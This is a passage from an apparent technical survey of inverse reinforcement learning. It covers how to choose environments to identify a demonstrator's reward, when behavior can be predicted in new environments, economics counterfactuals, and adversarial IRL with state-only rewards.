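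The second stage measures the reward of every other state relative to the best and worst states, which become traps that the agent can't leave. In each other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't affect behavior, so we can set the best reward to 1 and the worst to 0. The agent then gambles if p is greater than R(s) and stays if p is smaller. The experimenter sets p to the middle of the remaining range of possible values for R(s), observes the choice, and repeats. Economists have long used the same kind of gamble to measure how much people value things.

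Here is the search for a state whose reward is 0.3:

| Environment | Chance p of the best state | Agent's choice | Rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | Stay | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | Stay | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |

The middle of the final range is 0.305, and six environments always bring the error below 0.01. Each state can have its own p, so the searches for all the states run in the same environments. In total, O(log(d/ε)) environments are therefore enough for an error of at most ε. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the total is 26, with 10 for each of the two tournaments and 6 for the gambles.

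This search reveals much more than a single environment can, but it is fragile. One wrong choice by the demonstrator permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range, and wrong choices are most likely near the end, when staying and gambling are almost equally good. A demonstrator that liked one of the two actions for its own sake would bias every comparison. Amin and Singh also consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have such complete control over an environment.

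### Adding known rewards to the task

An experimenter can run a similar search by changing the task's reward while keeping the dynamics fixed. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who brings the same unknown reward θ to every task, while each task adds its own known reward R. The person acts optimally for θ + R. In driving, for example, R might reward a successful parallel park, and θ would include courtesy to pedestrians and not boxing in the neighboring cars.

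If the experimenter can choose the tasks, one environment is enough. In each state s, the person can stay or move to a reference state, whose rewards count as zero. The person stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, where θ(s) is the person's own reward for being in s and R(s) is the reward the experimenter adds. The experimenter can therefore find θ(s) to within ε by binary search on R(s). This takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations regardless of the number of states, because no tournament is necessary. The experimenter also learns the scale of θ, because R is known. For example, a person who leaves a state where R(s) is 0.3 must dislike being there by at least 0.3.

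In the other version of the problem, the tasks arrive in an order that wasn't designed to be informative. An assistant proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid that contains every candidate for θ and plans with the reward at its center. A correction shows that the person's policy beats the assistant's under the true reward, although the assistant's was at least as good under the reward at the center. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the center, and the assistant encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

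For d unknown numbers, each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). With ten states, one of them the reference, d is 9 and each correction removes at least 4.8 percent of the volume. Amin and colleagues prove that the assistant makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, whatever order the tasks come in. The assistant can stay within this bound without learning the reward. If the same task came up every day, the person would correct the assistant at most once, and most of θ would remain unknown. The bound also doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so an assistant that has made none for a long time can still fail at an unfamiliar task.

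### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Most experimenters have a limited set of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this case. The experimenter measures the feasible reward set by its volume and always picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the most volume, whatever the demonstrator does there.

In the three-state example, if each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent is exactly optimal, its choice of B over C in environment 1 removes half the cube of possible rewards. Environment 2, with the destinations swapped, would remove nothing more, because the agent would only confirm that it prefers B to C. In environment 3, the agent chooses between staying in A and going to B. If it goes to B, then B has the highest reward, which leaves a third of the cube. If it stays in A, the rewards from highest to lowest must be A, B, C, which leaves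 a sixth. The greedy rule selects environment 3 because it is certain to remove at least another sixth of the cube.

Environment 3 would have removed half the cube if the observer had tried it first. This is an example of diminishing returns, or submodularity. An observation contradicts the same rewards no matter when the observer makes it, but earlier observations may have already ruled some of them out.

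Diminishing returns also guarantee that the greedy rule can get close to the best possible strategy. Suppose that strategy is certain to remove a volume OPT using n environments. At any point, some environment must close at least 1/n of the gap between what the observer has removed and OPT, since otherwise n environments together couldn't close it. The greedy rule does at least this well each time, so after B environments the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)^B ≤ e^(−B/n) times its initial size. Therefore n ln(OPT/ε) greedy choices come within ε of OPT. If the best strategy needs 10 environments and the whole set has volume 1, then 46 greedy choices are enough for ε = 0.01.

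However, volume is a poor measure of error when there are many states. In a maze of 100 squares, the possible rewards form a cube in 100 dimensions, and a smaller cube with 1 percent of its volume still has sides 95.5 percent as long. An observer could therefore remove 99 percent of the volume and know hardly more about the reward of any particular square.

The greedy rule did much better than this worst case suggests when Amin and Singh tried it on their 10 × 10 mazes. The exact rule takes too much computation, so in each round they compared only 10 randomly generated mazes, using 1,000 rewards sampled from the feasible set. After 25 mazes, the error in the worst square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy rule matched after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error was over 5.

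Varying the mazes at random therefore achieved most of the improvement over a single maze. The further drop in error from 0.97 to 0.27 still matters, because only the lower error is small enough to distinguish a square with a reward of 1 from an empty one. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving by the end, while the greedy rule had not.

### Choosing where a wrong reward would cost the most

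Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. If no sensible agent would enter one corner of a maze, an observer doesn't need to know the reward there. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore selects environments by how much return could be lost because the reward is uncertain. The observer has a probability distribution over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. For a given environment, the Bayesian regret of a policy is the return it is expected to lose compared with an agent that knows the true reward. The observer finds the lowest regret any policy can achieve in each environment, then picks the environment where this minimum is highest.

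Suppose that after observing environment 1, the observer considers two rewards equally likely. One gives 1 per step in B and nothing elsewhere, and the other gives 2 per step in A and 1 in B. Going to B is optimal under both rewards in environments 1 and 2, so the regret there is zero. In environment 3, an agent with the first reward should go to B and an agent with the second should stay in A. The wrong choice has a regret of 1 under either reward, so the best policy has an expected regret of 0.5, and the observer selects environment 3.

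If the regret falls to zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them, even if the observer still can't tell which reward is true. In a demonstration with three goal squares and several lava squares, three mazes chosen this way were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava. An observer who used just the first maze would have seen the agent visit only the nearest goal.

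The method has one version for small problems and another for large or continuous ones. The second version replaces the full probability distribution with an approximation built from single reward estimates. Neither version has a guarantee on how many demonstrations it will need. Choosing environments is also slow, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for many combinations of environment and candidate reward.

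### Choosing by information gain

If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and data are unlimited, the observer can choose environments before seeing any demonstrations, because the rank test of Rolland and colleagues depends only on the dynamics and discount factors. With few demonstrations, the observer also needs to know how much each one is likely to reveal. Villin and colleagues address this problem with a method that has a guarantee.

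They assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with known λ, that each task lasts H steps, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With one feature for each state-action pair, this covers every reward r(s,a). The observer has a finite set of environments and wants a reward that works in all of them. They measure success by the largest loss, under the demonstrator's true reward, that an agent planning with the learned reward incurs in any environment in the set.

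The central idea is to measure information by the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward. If an agent always followed the same policy, its value would be linear in the reward. The value curves only because the agent changes its behavior as the reward changes. Strong curvature in some part of the reward means that behavior is sensitive to that part, so demonstrations reveal a lot about it, whereas they reveal nothing if the curvature is zero.

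An agent making a single choice between two actions takes one of them with probability p. If raising a reward by 1 widens the gap between the two actions' Q values by u, the curvature for that reward is u²p(1 − p)/λ. In environment 1 with λ = 1, raising the reward in B by 1 widens the gap by 1, so the curvature is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Raising the reward in A leaves the gap unchanged, so the curvature for that reward is zero. In environment 3, where the agent decides how long to stay in A, the curvature for the reward in A is 0.13. For a given u and λ, close decisions are the most informative, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half.

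With many unknown weights, the curvatures form a matrix H_P for each environment P, and H_k is the sum of these matrices over the first k rounds. The method then works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, observe each environment in turn. The curvature depends on the demonstrator's unknown reward, so the observer needs a rough estimate of that reward before the calculation means much.
2. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations, so that the behavior it predicts collects the same features, on average, as the demonstrator did.
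3. For each environment P, compute the information gain, which is the largest value of vᵀH_P v / vᵀH_k v over all reward changes v that the available environments can reveal.
4. Observe the environment with the largest gain, and return to step 2.

The ratio in step 3 divides the information an environment would add by the information the observer already has. Suppose the reward has two unknown parts, and the observer has accumulated information of 10 about the first and 0.5 about the second. An environment that adds 2 to the first has a gain of 0.2, while an environment that adds only 0.2 to the second has a gain of 0.4 and is the better choice.

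Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in an environment P is at most the gain of P times a factor that shrinks as the number of demonstrations per round grows. The estimate is least accurate where the observer has little information, and these errors matter in P only if behavior there is sensitive to them.

The gains can't stay large for long. Each observation with a large gain substantially increases the information about some part of the reward, but total information grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds, and there is a limited number of parts. It follows that the average gain over n rounds is at most about d_U log(n)/n, where d_U is the number of independent reward changes that the available environments can reveal together. No environment's gain ever rises, because the accumulated information only grows. Since the observer always picks the largest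 gain, the largest one left at the end can't be much above the average. With m demonstrations per round, the worst loss is then of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

apart from logarithms, where d⋆ is d_U multiplied by a measure of the noise in the demonstrations. (This assumes that m isn't too large and that the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds.) Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the loss. The number of available environments doesn't appear in the formula, although a larger set does need a longer warm-up. If the observer simply kept taking the environments in turn, the bound would contain the number of environments in place of d_U. Both bounds apply only to environments in the set.

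### How much the choice helps in practice

The guarantee has little bearing on the paper's experiments. Villin and colleagues' formulas would require a warm-up of more than a million rounds for the settings they used, but they ran 100 rounds, with a warm-up of about 33 or none. They acknowledge that their warm-up requirement is conservative.

In their simulations with ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, Villin and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing among them. The table gives the average worst loss in new environments after 100 demonstrations:

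| How the observer chose | Ten environments that differ evenly | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| By information gain, after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| By Bayesian regret | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments differ evenly, taking them in turn is almost as good as choosing carefully, and slightly better than choosing by regret. When they differ unevenly, choosing by information gain reduces the loss by about a third. Information gain mostly selects environments that have much in common with the others, plus the one that has least in common with them. The theory doesn't predict this advantage, because its bound improves on taking turns only if there are more environments than reward changes to learn about, and here there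 were only ten.

The largest reduction in demonstrations came from a set of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and the same three goals. Without a warm-up, choosing by information gain needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up matched it only after about 60 demonstrations. In the uneven environments too, the loss grew steadily with the length of the warm-up, although a warm-up of one third of the rounds raised it by only about 15 percent.

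The method often chose mazes in which walls cut the agent off from all three goals. A soft-optimal agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than any other. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts it as an advantage that its own rule tends to avoid impossible tasks, where every policy is about equally good and regret is close to zero. Impossible mazes are clearly useful when the agent is simulated, but a person might search for a way through or give up, and an observer who mistook either for random wandering would draw the wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

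Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, for cases where the observer can't go back to the demonstrator between rounds. They computed the information as if the reward were zero everywhere. In the ten uneven environments, this worked nearly as well as choosing step by step, but in the mazes it was worse than taking turns. How useful a maze is depends heavily on where the goals are, which the observer doesn't know at the start.

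These tests used only simulated demonstrators that matched the method's assumptions, in environments with known dynamics and few states. The method also has to find an optimal policy for every available environment in each round, which would take a lot of computation in a large problem. Villin and colleagues suggest using neural networks to extend it to larger problems but have not tested this.

### When a teacher chooses

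Someone who knows the reward and wants to teach it to a machine can choose environments with much less guesswork. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* considers a teacher who can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or press an emergency stop. Each piece of feedback implies that one trajectory is at least as good as another, which gives the learner a linear inequality on the reward's weights. The teacher lists every inequality that feedback in any of the training environments could produce, then repeatedly adds the environment that supplies the most missing inequalities until none are missing. The teacher selects pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

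The tests used 50 small grids with different layouts and held out 10 for evaluation. When the teacher chose its feedback carefully, the learner's policies lost nothing in the held-out grids, for every type of feedback tested. Losses were substantial when the teacher spread the same amount of feedback at random. The careful teacher's demonstrations used 4.3 environments on average and the random teacher's used 5.2, so the careful teacher's advantage came mainly from which environments and examples it used rather than from the number of environments. An observer who doesn't know the reward can't copy this strategy, because listing the inequalities requires knowing which trajectories are better.

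### When the observer is part of the environment

In a game, one player's behavior is part of the other player's environment, so a player can run experiments just by changing how it acts. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. In one of their examples, a ranger wants to learn what motivates a poacher.

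Suppose the poacher can go north or south, prefers the north by 1, and loses c if the ranger is in the same place. If the ranger patrols the north with probability q, the north is better for the poacher by 1 − c(2q − 1). When the ranger splits patrols equally, c cancels out. With λ = 1, the poacher then goes north 73 percent of the time whatever the value of c, so c cannot be inferred from data collected under this patrol. If the ranger patrols the north 80 percent of the time, a poacher with c = 1 goes there 60 percent of the time, while a poacher with c = 5 goes there only 12 percent of the time.

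Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single leader policy guarantees that the leader will learn enough to play well, even from unlimited data. Their remedy, which resembles that of Villin and colleagues, is to begin with a warm-up and then use the policy expected to give the most information under the current estimate. After K further interactions, the leader's loss is of order 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

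The loss shrinks more slowly than the 1/n rate of Villin and colleagues because the leader and the follower have different objectives. An agent that plans with a slightly wrong estimate of its own reward ends up near the maximum of a smooth objective, where a small error reduces its reward very little, but a leader that slightly mispredicts the follower can lose an amount proportional to the error.

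In a simulated anti-poaching game, the active method matched or beat all the alternatives, including some that learned from a leader who already played the game's equilibrium strategy. Each player makes one choice per round, and no state carries over between rounds. In a game with states, the leader would also have to steer play toward situations where the follower's choices are informative, and Bergerault and colleagues leave that problem open.

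## Predicting behavior when the exact reward cannot be recovered

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing behavior, in however many environments, cannot identify the reward up to a constant when part of the state is an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value. Examples are the weather and, for a small investor, the stock market.

Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day. Its actions don't affect how many sunny days lie ahead, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't change the agent's choices. This is still true if the weather affects how the actions work, or if some environments are sunnier than others. The observer can therefore add one number to all the rewards for sunny days and a different number to all the rewards for rainy days and still fit all the observed behavior, and the same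 holds for the values of any other exogenous variable.

A dislike of walking in the rain does affect choices, because it depends on the action as well as the weather. The theorem also assumes that the variable is exogenous in every environment. A demonstrator that could travel somewhere sunnier would reveal how much it values sunshine.

Where the theorem does apply, an observer can predict behavior without fully identifying the reward. The missing numbers don't matter for prediction, because a bonus for sunshine has no effect on behavior in any of the environments.

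### When two environments predict a third

Suppose the observer has records from two environments and wants to predict behavior in a third. Let M₂ be the matrix from the rank test for the two observed environments, and M₃ the matrix for all three. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the two records gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if

rank M₃ = rank M₂ + |S|.

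The third environment adds |S| unknowns, one for the value of each state there. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, the new equations determine those values but add no information about the reward. Any reward change that leaves behavior the same in the observed environments then also leaves it the same in the new one. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits both records but predicts the wrong behavior in the third environment. The observer can therefore be sure of predicting behavior in a new environment if and only if observing it would reveal nothing new about the reward.

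In the three-state example, the records from environments 1 and 2 give a rank of 4 and leave the reward in A undetermined. If the new environment is the one where x leads to B only nine times in ten, the rank rises by 3 to 7, and the prediction is safe because the agent still leaves A immediately. If the new environment is environment 3, where the agent can stay in A, the rank rises by 4 to 8, and the prediction depends on the unknown reward.

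Rolland and colleagues tested the theorem on a windy grid. Each state combines the agent's square with the current wind direction, for 100 × 4 = 400 states. At each step the wind pushes the agent one extra square, and the next wind direction is random. The environments differ only in how likely each direction is. Each additional demonstrator, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of possible rewards, but more did not narrow it further. The reward fitted to four demonstrators differed from the true one by more than a constant, yet it produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

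They conjecture that four demonstrators are enough because the wind has four directions. There is good reason to expect this, since a wind distribution is a list of four probabilities, and weighted combinations of four sufficiently different lists can produce any other. A reward change that has no effect under those four distributions therefore has no effect under any other. The changes that four demonstrators cannot rule out include any folded potential that depends only on the agent's square. These are harmless as long as each action and wind direction moves the agent as before, but they could make predictions wrong if someone added walls to the grid.

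The other test used a model from corporate finance in which a firm decides how much to invest. Its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of exogenous productivity. The random shocks to productivity had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one observed environment and 0.04 in the other. The rank was 552, far below the 799 required for identification. Even so, the records were enough to predict the firm's behavior in a third environment, where the standard deviation was 0.6.

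A rank of 552 with 800 unknowns leaves 248 degrees of freedom, and the exogenous variable accounts for only 20 of them. The others come from potentials whose expected next value is the same at both levels of volatility. These include any potential that depends only on capital, since volatility doesn't affect how investment changes capital.

### Restricting the reward to known features

An observer who knows what the reward can depend on may be able to identify it even when the state includes an exogenous variable. When the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, Rolland and colleagues add the d unknown weights to the linear system, along with equations that require the reward to have this form. If no combination of the features is constant, two environments identify the reward exactly, including its additive constant, if and only if the enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + d.

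In the investment model, the firm's reward is its output, plus the capital left after depreciation, minus the cost of new investment. With these three quantities as features, the rank is 803 (2 × 400 + 3). The same two environments that left 248 numbers free now determine all three weights, because the features exclude every alternative reward consistent with the records, such as a bonus for high productivity.

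The result depends on having the right features. If the firm also disliked changing its capital quickly, the equations would generally have no exact solution, so the observer could tell that something was missing. The observer couldn't detect a missing bonus for high productivity from the records, but that omission wouldn't affect predictions as long as productivity stayed exogenous.

### Which interventions an observer can predict

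Economists usually have data from only one environment and want to know how people or firms would respond to a particular change. They call such a prediction a counterfactual, and they call it identified if all the rewards that fit the data agree on it. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give exact conditions for a wide range of changes:

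| Change | Do all rewards that fit predict the same behavior? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action and leave the effects of the others unchanged | Yes |
| Add an action | Only if its reward and dynamics are matching combinations of those of existing actions |
| Multiply the rewards of some actions but not others | No |
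| Give one group another group's rewards for one of two actions | No |
| Change the dynamics or the discount factor | Only under a restrictive condition |

Shaping helps explain these results. Rewards that fit the same environment differ by a folded shaping term, which doesn't affect behavior. If an intervention adds the same known amount to two of these rewards, the difference between them stays the same and still has no effect on behavior. If the intervention multiplies the rewards of only one action, it changes only part of the shaping term. The new difference is no longer a shaping term, so the two rewards can predict different behavior.

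A reward for being in B and a reward for doing x both fit the data from environment 1. If a tax takes away 2 whenever the agent does x, both rewards predict that the share for x will fall from 73 to 27 percent. If the intervention instead doubles any reward the agent gets for x itself, the reward for being in B predicts no change, while the reward for doing x predicts a rise to 88 percent.

For a change in dynamics, the condition is that the matrix (I − γT(a))(I − γT(b))⁻¹ stays the same for every action a, where b is any fixed reference action. Few realistic changes satisfy this condition, which is equivalent to Rolland and colleagues' test with one observed environment instead of two.

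The data can therefore be enough to predict the effect of one intervention but not of a similar one. In John Rust's bus engine problem, the response to a fixed increase in the cost of replacing an engine is identified, but the response to a 10 percent increase is not, unless the observer assumes more about the costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also simulate firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers often estimate such models by setting one kind of cost to zero. If they set the firm's fixed costs to zero, estimated profits are too high, so estimated entry costs must also be too high to explain why more firms don't enter. The model then exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs. If researchers instead set the scrap value of a closing firm to zero, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

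Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land prices, which they treated as a measure of the value function, because choices alone do not determine it. The prices were inconsistent with the zero costs. The model with zero costs and the model estimated using land prices predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted opposite effects from a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax would cause.

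Assumptions about the form of the reward can make more counterfactuals identifiable. In many economic models, the reward consists of a fixed cost, which depends on the action and on states the agent controls, plus a return that also varies with exogenous market conditions. If market conditions vary enough, the data identify how the reward depends on them but not the fixed costs. The remaining ambiguity is a potential that depends only on the controlled states, so it does not affect predictions when the only change is in how market conditions evolve. An economist who accepts this form can therefore use data from one environment to predict the effect of more volatile demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most published predictions of this type are identified if the assumed form is correct.

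Predicting behavior isn't always enough to predict how much better or worse off the agent will be. Someone who enjoys sunshine may behave exactly like someone who doesn't, but would lose more if the climate became rainier. If the intervention only adds known amounts to the rewards, we can also identify the change in welfare, because shaping lowers the value of each state by the same amount before and after the intervention.

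### Approximate predictions and the angle between environments

These conditions concern exact predictions, and even a very small change in the dynamics can violate them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed earlier that exact prediction under all dynamics close to the observed ones requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Exact prediction is possible without this in the windy grid and the investment model only because their new environments differ from the old ones in a single respect.

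For approximate predictions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between their spaces of undetectable reward changes. For example, two pages of an open book can be treated as flat planes that meet at the spine. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one page and a direction in the other. It is zero because both directions can run along the spine. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between one direction in each page when both must be perpendicular to the spine, and it measures how far the book is open.

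The spaces for the two environments take the place of the pages, and the constants take the place of the spine. With n states, there are n principal angles. We find each one by choosing a direction of length 1 in each space, v and w, that makes

cos θ = v · w

as large as possible, with v and w perpendicular to the directions already chosen in their own spaces. The second, θ₂, is the angle in their guarantee for rewards learned from two environments. The last, θ_max, is the largest.

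That guarantee covers any new dynamics and is strongest when θ₂ is large. A reward learned from only one environment can still transfer to another if θ_max between them is small. If the demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent that plans with that reward in the new environment loses at most

max{ c₁ε̂, c₂D² sin² θ_max }.

D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the problem. More data can reduce the term with ε̂ but not the one with θ_max.

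In the three-state example, θ_max is about 3 degrees between environment 1 and the variation where x leads to B nine times in ten. It is 90 degrees between environments 1 and 2, whose destinations are swapped. The term that more data can't reduce is therefore about 360 times smaller for the first pair than for the second.

The limit D is essential because it rules out rewards with very large potentials, such as 400 in C. With this limit, small changes in dynamics cause only small losses.

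The guarantee for two environments also weakens quickly as the demonstrator becomes more consistent. With the usual entropy bonus, it includes a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. Halving λ squares this factor. A demonstrator with a small λ rarely takes inferior actions, so its choices reveal little about how much worse those actions are.

Villin and colleagues also bound the part of the loss in a new environment that more demonstrations can't reduce. This part is at most proportional to g⊥B², where B limits the size of the reward's weights and g⊥ measures how strongly behavior in the new environment responds to reward changes that none of the observed environments can reveal. This part of the loss disappears under the condition from Rolland and colleagues' theorem, adapted to fixed-length tasks.

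This part can be large enough to make learning a reward worse than copying behavior. In Villin and colleagues' simulations with ten environments, when the environments differed evenly, behavior cloning from a single environment had an average worst loss of 0.15, compared with 0.18 for a reward learned from a single environment. When the environments differed unevenly, the losses were 0.20 and 0.24. A method that learned one robust policy by imitating demonstrators in several environments had losses of 0.05 in the even case and 0.24 in the uneven case, both higher than for a reward learned from all ten environments in turn.

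Observers usually estimate a reward in one environment and then plan with it in another, so mistakes in the estimate carry over directly into the plan. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead solve the Bellman equations of both environments together. In their analysis, small errors in solving the original environment's equations have only a second-order effect on the result, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment support this. Villin and colleagues note that the guarantees require the original data to cover the situations the agent will encounter in the new environment. Solving the equations jointly makes better use of the data, but it can't supply information about the reward that the original behavior doesn't contain.

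### Acting when the rewards disagree

Sometimes an agent has to act in a new environment where the rewards that fit the old one imply different actions. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) computes upper and lower bounds on quantities such as average welfare instead of picking one of these rewards. It also shows how mild assumptions narrow the range, and applies the method to firms' export decisions. The bounds summarize what the data imply, but an agent still needs a rule for choosing its actions.

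One rule is to minimize the worst possible loss. Suppose an observer of environment 1 must act in environment 2 and considers only two possible rewards, one for being in B and one for doing x. Under this rule, the observer should toss a fair coin to choose between x and y, which limits its expected loss to 0.5 under either reward. In larger problems, the rule can be very cautious and hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the worst loss is infinite.

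*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes minimizing the average loss over the feasible set. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is optimal for the average reward. The agent can therefore plan with this average reward, called the centroid.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. The paper shows that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, a natural choice, favors some policies over others before the observer has seen any behavior. It instead proposes giving equal weight to all rewards whose value functions and gaps between actions stay within fixed limits. All the policies the demonstrator might follow then have the same total weight in the original environment, but they may not in the new one.

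With these weights, if the demonstrator is exactly optimal, then in each state it visits the centroid is 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for the alternatives. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale. Each reward that fits has its own value function v, and these functions average to zero because the weights treat positive and negative values symmetrically. Computing the centroid requires only the demonstrations, and planning with it in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal there for the demonstrator's true reward.

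In a new environment, however, the centroid mostly rewards the agent for repeating what the demonstrator did. In the paper's simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the four movement actions had reversed effects in the new environment, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions as much as possible in the states where the demonstrator had taken them. In the three-state example, the centroid from environment 1 is the reward with v = 0, under which all of the demonstrator's behavior comes from a liking for x. An agent that plans with this reward in environment 2 always takes x and ends up in C. Under the weights used, a liking for x is at least as plausible as a liking for B, so an observer who has reason to think the demonstrator cares mainly about where it ends up should use different weights.

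## State-only rewards and tests of transfer

An observer with records from only one environment can still narrow the possible rewards by assuming something about their form. The best-known assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. Fu and colleagues built an algorithm on this assumption to learn a disentangled reward, which they define as one that yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set.

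### Adversarial IRL

The algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), is for problems such as robot control, where nobody can write down the transition probabilities and the observer has to try actions and see what happens. It alternates between training a policy for a learning agent and training a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that looks at a single move and estimates the probability D that the demonstrator made it and not the learning agent. It has the form

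D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learning agent's current policy and f is a function that training adjusts. The learning agent then improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This simplifies to f − log π, which over a whole trajectory amounts to f plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1.

In environment 1 the demonstrator takes x in state A 73 percent of the time. If the learning agent starts by taking x half the time, the best discriminator has D = 0.73/(0.73 + 0.5) = 0.59 for x and 0.35 for y, so f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for x and log 0.27 = −1.31 for y. The learning agent earns more from x, so it shifts toward x until it also takes x 73 percent of the time. The discriminator can then only guess, and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

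That f is the reward with v = 0, which transfers no better than a copied policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, the observer keeps g as the learned reward and throws h away. Environment 1 shows why this can work. When training is complete, the split has to reproduce f for every move:

g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.31
g(A) + 0.5h(C) − h(A) = −1.31
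g(B) − 0.5h(B) = 0
g(C) − 0.5h(C) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(B) − h(C) = 2, and the last two then give g(B) − g(C) = 1. Both are correct because staying in B forever is worth 2 more than staying in C, and each step in B earns 1 more. Since g is the same for both actions in A, only h can explain the demonstrator's preference for x, so h has to take on the values of the states where the actions lead. If g could also depend on the action, g could explain the whole preference and h could be anything.

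The equations leave g(A) open, because raising g(A) and h(A) by the same amount changes nothing. A theorem in the appendix to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which no such gaps remain. If the true reward r depends only on the state, each action has a single possible outcome, and a condition on the links between states holds, then g equals r up to a constant and h equals the value function V up to a constant. At the end of training, f must equal r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to the split and rearranging gives

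g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left-hand side doesn't depend on where the agent goes next, so V − h must be the same at every state the agent can reach in one step from s. If enough states share predecessors, V − h is the same everywhere, so g − r is constant too.

The proof fails when actions have random outcomes. The demonstrator's log π(a|s) doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so f would need to have the same value for every possible outcome of an action, and so would h. But the true value function usually differs between outcomes. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as an estimate, from a single sampled outcome, of how much better the action is than average. This is reasonable in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that g will equal r.

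Adversarial IRL is also a counterexample to the claim discussed earlier that a reward must be state-only to be disentangled under all dynamics. If g is the true reward, f is g plus a shaping term that uses h and the actual next state, so f also gives the right optimal policy under any dynamics. Discarding h is necessary only if the discount factor might change.

### When one environment identifies a state-only reward

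The condition on links is that all states are linked to one another. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Links also chain, so if B is linked to C and C to D, then B is linked to D. In environment 1, B and C are linked through A, but no state leads to A, so g(A) remains undetermined. Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can also stay put.

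They use the condition in a more general theorem, which drops the assumption that each action has a single outcome. The theorem is that any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy is disentangled under all dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that the role of the actions isn't precisely stated, and that the condition is too weak on some readings. Their example is an environment with only one action, which can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward.

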